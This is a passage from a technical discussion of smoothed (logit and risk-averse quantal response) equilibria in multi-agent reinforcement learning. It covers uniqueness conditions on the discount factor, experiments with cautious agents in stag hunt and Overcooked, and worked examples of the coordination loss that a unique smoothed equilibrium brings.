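With smoothed choice, a unique equilibrium in each state does not guarantee a unique equilibrium over time. In the favour game, only one player chooses in each state, so for given future payoffs the logit rule gives exactly one set of choice probabilities for any ε. But with ε = 0.02, the game has one equilibrium in which players do the favour about 0.7% of the time and another in which they almost always do it. As with private noise, players' expectations about the future can support both.

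To exclude this, Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 paper also limits the discount factor. When D is a distance that changes by at most a factor L as strategies change, the repeated updating of action values is a contraction if

γ < m / (m + 2L(√|A₁| + √|A₂|)).

If m equals L and each player has two actions, γ must be below 0.15. For γ = 0.9, m must be at least 51 times L, so the penalties must be very strong compared with how quickly D changes. The 2026 paper covers a wider choice of penalties but still requires γ to be below a threshold. Under its conditions, a learning method that updates strategies faster than action values converges to the equilibrium.

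Gonzales and colleagues avoid the loop by studying games with a fixed number of steps, where the whole game has a unique equilibrium if every step does.

### Experiments with cautious agents

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) compared their method with two standard learning methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, in a chase game where two pursuers learned to catch a target with a fixed strategy. Over five runs, their method averaged 36.74 (standard deviation 2.65), MAPPO 35.50 (4.91), and MADDPG 30.20 (9.53). In a gridworld game about cooperation, ten cautious training runs also gave more consistent rewards than ten risk-neutral ones. Some of these experiments used parameters outside the range that the paper's theorem covers.

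Consistent rewards do not show that strategies from different runs are compatible, and Zhang and Mazumdar did not pair players from separate runs in these tests.

Gonzales and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners, first in a stag hunt on a grid. Two players get 4 each for hunting a stag together. A player gets 2 for hunting a hare, whatever the partner does, and nothing for hunting a stag alone. In self-play, the less cautious agents hunted stags and had a combined return of about 60, while the most cautious hunted hares and had about 20. The cautious agents kept more of their return when a partner behaved erratically, but their return was lower to begin with.

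Gonzales and colleagues call hunting hares the risk-dominant choice. On payoffs alone the two actions tie, since a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action expects 2 from each. But hares are closer to the players' starting positions, which may favour hunting them in the full game.

The second environment was Overcooked, in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. The smoothed methods did better in self-play than a method based on Nash equilibria. When a fixed action replaced the partner's choice 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward. The Nash agents, the risk-neutral quantal response agents and the least cautious agents kept less than 40%.

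They also paired agents trained by different methods. Moderately cautious agents earned about two to three times as much as their Nash partners, while risk-neutral quantal response agents earned about as much as Nash agents. This suggests that caution helped more than randomness did. But both agents receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference between partners must come from the extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot. The difference therefore measures which agent did more of these steps, not how well the pair coordinated.

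All these results come from a single training seed. The pairings also mix different algorithms, whereas separate planners might use the same algorithm with different samples. The results are evidence that cautious agents tolerate unexpected behaviour, but they don't show whether two such agents would independently choose compatible plans.

### The price of a single equilibrium

A logit player chooses the strategy that maximises its payoff plus ε times the strategy's entropy, so the player can gain at most ε·ln|A| by switching to an exact best response, where |A| is its number of actions. The actual gain may be much smaller, but the loss compared with the best equilibrium can still be large. The table uses success probabilities of 0.81 for (L,L), 0.79 for (R,R) and 0 for a mismatch. In the last two rows, the players know these probabilities exactly.

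| How the players choose | Each picks L | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best exact equilibrium | 100% | 0.729 |
| Higher estimate, 1,000 calls per pair | 87% | 0.562 |
| Logit rule, ε = 0.5 | 51.6% | 0.361 |
| Risk-averse version, ε = 0.13 and τ = 2 | 52.2% | 0.361 |

Both smoothed equilibria are unique, and neither player could gain more than 0.02 by deviating alone. Yet the players get half of what they would get in the best equilibrium, and much less than separate planners who follow their own estimates. The cautious players use a smaller ε but still randomise almost evenly. They are cautious only about the other player's behaviour, and tossing a coin gives about the same expected payoff whatever the other does.

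Caution is more useful in the earlier stag hunt, where L gives each player 0.72 only if both pick it and R gives 0.54 regardless. With ε = 0.13 and τ = 2, the players pick R about 98% of the time and get an average of 0.53 each. They give up the chance of 0.72 but almost never risk getting nothing.

The players must also use the same parameters. With ε = 0.55 and τ = 0.5, the stag hunt again has a unique equilibrium, but each player now picks L 37% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.44. If one player uses these parameters while the other uses ε = 0.13 and τ = 2, each computes the only equilibrium of its own version of the game, but the first player gets only 0.35.

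The players must even scale their payoffs the same way, because the same ε makes choices much less random for a player who leaves out the factor (1−γ). A single designer can fix these details for all the agents, but independent designers would have to agree on them in advance, as they would on a selection rule.

### What happens at an exact tie

When the two routes are equally good, swapping the names L and R leaves the game unchanged, so the swap turns any equilibrium into an equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, the swap must leave it unchanged, so each player picks L half the time. This holds for the logit rule, its risk-averse version and any other method that ignores labels and always returns a single pair of independent strategies.

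Such players get 0.36, the same as separate planners who choose at random. Each correctly predicts that the other will toss a coin, so their plans agree, but their routes match only half the time. In a global game with an exact tie, the noise in the players' data has the same effect as the coin.

Labelling one route as preferred would break the symmetry, but smoothing makes the label less effective. Suppose a match is worth 0.72, ε = 0.36, and the logit rule adds a bonus for picking L. The bonus must be about 0.41 before each player picks L 95% of the time. If the players instead break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, they can choose L every time without a bonus, provided they know the routes are tied.
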